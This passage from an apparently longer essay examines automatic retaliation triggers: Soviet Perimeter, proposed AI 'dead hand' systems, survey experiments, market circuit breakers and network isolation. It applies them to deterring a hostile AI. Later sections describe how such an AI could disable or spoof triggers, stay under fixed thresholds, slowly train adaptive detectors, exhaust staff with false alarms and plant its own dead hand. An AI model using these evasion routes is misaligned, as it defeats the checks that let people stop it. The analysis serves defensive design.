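1. Leaders who suspect an attack send a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command opens the channels for one. It also allows a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
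2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, ground shocks, radiation and air pressure.
3. The reserve post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff, the top military command.
4. If there have been explosions and the post can reach neither, it can order a launch.
5. Command missiles take off and broadcast the order by radio as they fly over the missile fields.
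6. The surviving missiles receive the order directly and launch without any action by their local crews.

The preliminary command does not launch anything, so leaders can send it on fairly weak evidence. They can then wait for explosions to confirm the attack, and can still choose not to respond.

American intelligence tracked a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984, but it looked like two ordinary missile launches 40 minutes apart. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command missile at a test site in southern Russia. The missile relayed the order from space to an ICBM in Kazakhstan. The gap between the launches was longer than the flight of an American ICBM. Perimeter could be this slow because only some of the missiles had to survive.

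Former officials disagree about how automatic step 4 was. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and that the rest needed no people. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that nobody had to push a button, although commanders would switch the system on only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the automatic trigger, said in Hines's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* (1993) that it never became a reality and that the chief of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's own advice.

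*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports the same split among other witnesses. One general said the Soviets stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, but several others said the military had deployed one.

Podvig's account deserves more weight because it draws on Soviet documents as well as memories. The documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, that too few leaders supported it, and that the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Perimeter therefore seems to have passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it the same way. Nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom those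 officers had to refuse.

Some Soviet officials had wanted to tell the Americans whenever the automatic mode was on, so that the Americans would see no point in killing the Soviet leadership. But the Soviet Union did not try to explain its launch procedures to the United States, so Perimeter could have done little to deter an attack until the Americans found out about it. It may still have made war less likely, because leaders who expect retaliation to go ahead after their deaths have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

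### An American dead hand

Two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed a system that would act much earlier than Perimeter. They worried that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president at most six minutes to decide. They considered three other remedies:

- building forces that are harder to destroy, such as ICBMs on trucks and trains;
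- striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming;
- placing missiles near rivals' borders, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control.

They saw serious drawbacks in each of the first three options. Their fourth was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had already approved, and direct forces to carry it out.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) added that a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. They argue that this gives the president more say than today's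 procedure, because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would otherwise face the decision for the first time with missiles in the air.

To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment. People would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Suppose three algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks and their errors are independent. All three would recognise only about 86% (0.95³) of attacks. In nearly all other cases the algorithms would disagree and people would have to decide, which would bring back the delay the system was meant to remove. An attacker could cause that delay by fooling just one algorithm.

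In a direct reply, *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denied that the new Russian weapons had changed much. Submarines could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles during the Cold War, and a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance, which gives leaders more time. AI Frontiers argues that glide vehicles give leaders less time, because they can steer around sensors and get much closer before being detected. Both could be partly right. Satellites should still detect the heat of the launch, but radars may pick up the vehicle late. A president might then have plenty of time but little confirmation, and an automatic system would have the same poor evidence.

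O'Brien also objects that an adversary would feed the system false data before a war and destroy its sensors during one. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that plays the board game Go better than any person, but a Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, which a warning system under attack may lack. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, letters of last resort for American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. These look like better remedies for a country whose submarines would survive anyway, since its main problem is keeping someone in authority alive and in contact.

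### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Even a poor automatic system might deter an adversary if it convinced them that retaliation would follow. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other a Russian AI would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

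| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation: 20% strongly opposed attacking the Russian troops, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Higher with automation: support for attacking was about 9 points lower |
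| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automatic threat still seemed more credible, but the evidence that it made people back down was weaker.

Members of Parliament, by contrast, were more willing to give in to the automatic threat, although they thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought a new kind of threat would be an easier excuse to give voters. It may also matter that each politician saw both versions, while members of the public saw only one. Reading two nearly identical stories may make people feel that the difference should change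 their answer. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later summary for a wider audience, reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first group of respondents showed both effects.

The result is partly bad news for defenders. Russia was the aggressor in the story, and automation helped it keep others from intervening. A state that attacked with AI could make the same kind of threat to lower its victim's willingness to retaliate, w.

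### What carries over to an AI opponent

The survey shows how people react when a machine threatens them, so it provides no direct evidence about how an AI would react to an automatic threat from people. An AI doesn't answer to voters, and it may not share the unease that seems to have influenced the politicians.

The reasoning behind the experiment carries over better. An automatic system retaliates even when doing so would harm its own side, so automation can replace a doubtful w with something close to 1. In the earlier example of an internet shutdown, the leaders' reluctance kept r at 0.05, so the AI would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than 19 times what it could gain. If the shutdown were automatic, r would rise to 0.5, the chance that the shutdown works, and the AI would be deterred if it stood to lose more than it could gain.

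But this assumes that the trigger still works when the AI attacks. If there is an 80% chance that the AI can disable it first, r falls to 0.1 and the required loss rises to nine times the gain. A human adversary would also want to disable the trigger, but an AI unusually good at finding software flaws has a better chance. It could start long before the attack, and the defenders might still believe the threat was in place.

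An AI could also fake the conditions that trigger retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers might use an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies. A state usually has to fear retaliation, but a rogue AI might welcome a war between the countries trying to shut it down, provided it could survive without their power stations. Perimeter would be fairly hard to deceive because its sensors measure several physical effects of an explosion. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to weapons still on their way, so an attacker who controlled the warning data could set it off without exploding anything.

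The simplest way to defeat an automatic response is to avoid triggering it. Perimeter does nothing if an AI disables the missiles' communications without a nuclear explosion. Likewise, if software isolates a network after an intruder takes over 1,000 computers in one day, an AI can take over 900 a day and control 27,000 after a month.

### Fixed and adaptive triggers

A fixed trigger follows a rule that people wrote in advance, such as cutting the power to a data centre after 24 hours without contact from its inspectors. Engineers can test such a rule, and governments can explain it to an adversary, which deterrence requires. The rule also gives an AI inside the building a reason not to cut communications. But the AI knows that to keep the power on, it has to fake a message from the inspectors every day.

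An adaptive trigger learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual. It might detect an attack nobody had foreseen, but its designers may not be able to say what will set it off. Schwartz and Horowitz note that machine learning is harder to understand than fixed rules and so more prone to unexpected errors. An AI could also train the trigger to accept its behaviour by increasing its activity gradually. If the trigger compares each week with the one before and ignores increases of up to 5%, an AI that increases its activity by 5% a week will be almost 13 times as active after a year. A fixed limit would catch it at some point.

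Defenders could combine the two by keeping a fixed upper limit and letting the adaptive system order only small, reversible steps. They could also announce that a limit exists but choose its level at random. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 1,000 computers a day, an AI that takes 900 in a day has an 89% chance of exceeding it. For this to work, the defenders would have to store the limit where the AI cannot read it.

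Neither a fixed rule nor an adaptive one looks good enough to control nuclear launch. A fixed rule is easier to trust but easier for an attacker to avoid, and an adaptive one would have to learn about nuclear war without any real examples. This difficulty would remain even if the AI running the trigger were far more capable than today's, because its opponent might be equally capable and would need to succeed only once.

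### Would governments let a machine launch?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch decision to AI. Leaders usually trust their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. Militaries also have less need for AI in nuclear strikes than in ordinary combat, where it helps to find moving targets, because most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

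The Soviet leadership's refusal to adopt the automatic mode supports this argument. But a leader who fears assassination may see an automatic system as a way to keep control after death. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would still choose every response, but months in advance. North Korea moved toward automatic retaliation in 2022, when it passed a law requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the weapons.

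Schwartz and Horowitz count the United States, China, Britain and France among the nuclear powers that have made some public commitment to human control. Russia has made no such pledge. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the progress modest and say much work remains, although they add that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon.

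These pledges are public statements, and other countries cannot inspect the software behind them. A government could also keep its promise while automating everything around the decision. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* warned in 2024 of "creeping automation" if states did not reach formal agreements. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that more countries might build dead hands if AI began to threaten nuclear arsenals.

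The promises cover nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a government from automating the shutdown of a data centre or the isolation of a network.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

Financial markets have used automatic pauses for decades. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered so quickly that the event became known as the flash crash. According to a report market regulators published that September, an investment company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when more contracts were changing hands, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

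At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that the next sales could set off a cascade of falling prices, and it stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then began to rise after trading resumed.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out the cause of the crash, but it seems to have helped by breaking the loop in which each sale led to the next and giving buyers a moment to return. The timing does not prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. It also covered only the futures market. Many individual shares went on trading at absurd prices, some for a cent, and most did not return to sensible levels until about 3 p.m.

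Longer halts do give people time to think. For most of the trading day, the main American stock exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes them until the next day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

People who expect a halt may act before it starts. In January 2016, China's stock markets introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the fourth day of the new rules, prices hit both limits within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rules that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, but prices might have fallen anyway because investors were already worried about China's economy and currency.

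### Cutting off compromised networks

Security software can pause part of a computer network in a similar way. When it detects signs of an attack, such as a program that copies passwords or encrypts many files, it blocks every connection to the affected computer except the one the security team uses to examine it. The team can reconnect the computer if the alarm was false.

Speed matters because the damage multiplies. Early in the Slammer worm outbreak, the number of infected machines would have grown by a factor of 2.3 if software had cut them off after 10 seconds, and by a factor of about 130 if a person had taken a minute to approve the same step.

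Automatic isolation also lets software act on an attack before people assess it, which reverses the usual order of the response chain. In the first section's example, leaders had no time to decide because T was 12 minutes and the other steps took 14. If isolation delayed the attack by an hour, T would grow to 72 minutes and leaders would have 58 minutes to decide.

That hour helps only if the pause stops the attacker. A stock exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once because every order goes through its computers. No one controls a whole country's networks in this way. An AI inside an isolated network can keep damaging whatever else is there, and its copies elsewhere can keep working. It can also keep planning unless the pause stops the computers it runs on. If it thinks at 100 times human speed, a one-hour pause gives it the equivalent of 100 hours to plan its next move.

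An AI that expects to be isolated could prepare in several ways. Like the Chinese investors, it may hurry to act before the limit is reached. It could create its own dead hand by leaving programs in each network that do their damage as soon as they lose contact with it. Or it could cause repeated false alarms until the staff grew tired of the interruptions and raised the limit.

A pause is therefore most likely to give people time against an AI that is still breaking in. If software had isolated the first computer that the models took over in AISI's test, the models would have had to find another way in, and people would have had hours to look for them. Isolation can help much less against an AI that has spent months getting into ten networks and damages them all in the same second.

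Defenders should require a person to approve reconnecting an isolated system. A trading halt ends by itself, but if isolation did too, an AI could wait for it to expire. Small pauses are also safer than large ones. If software checks a million computers a day and wrongly isolates one in 100,000, it will inconvenience ten people. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if each alarm shut down a hospital's entire network.

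Governments would also have to decide beforehand which connections the software may never cut. If an AI could trigger a pause that cut the president off from the missile crews, it could use the defenders' own software to end T.
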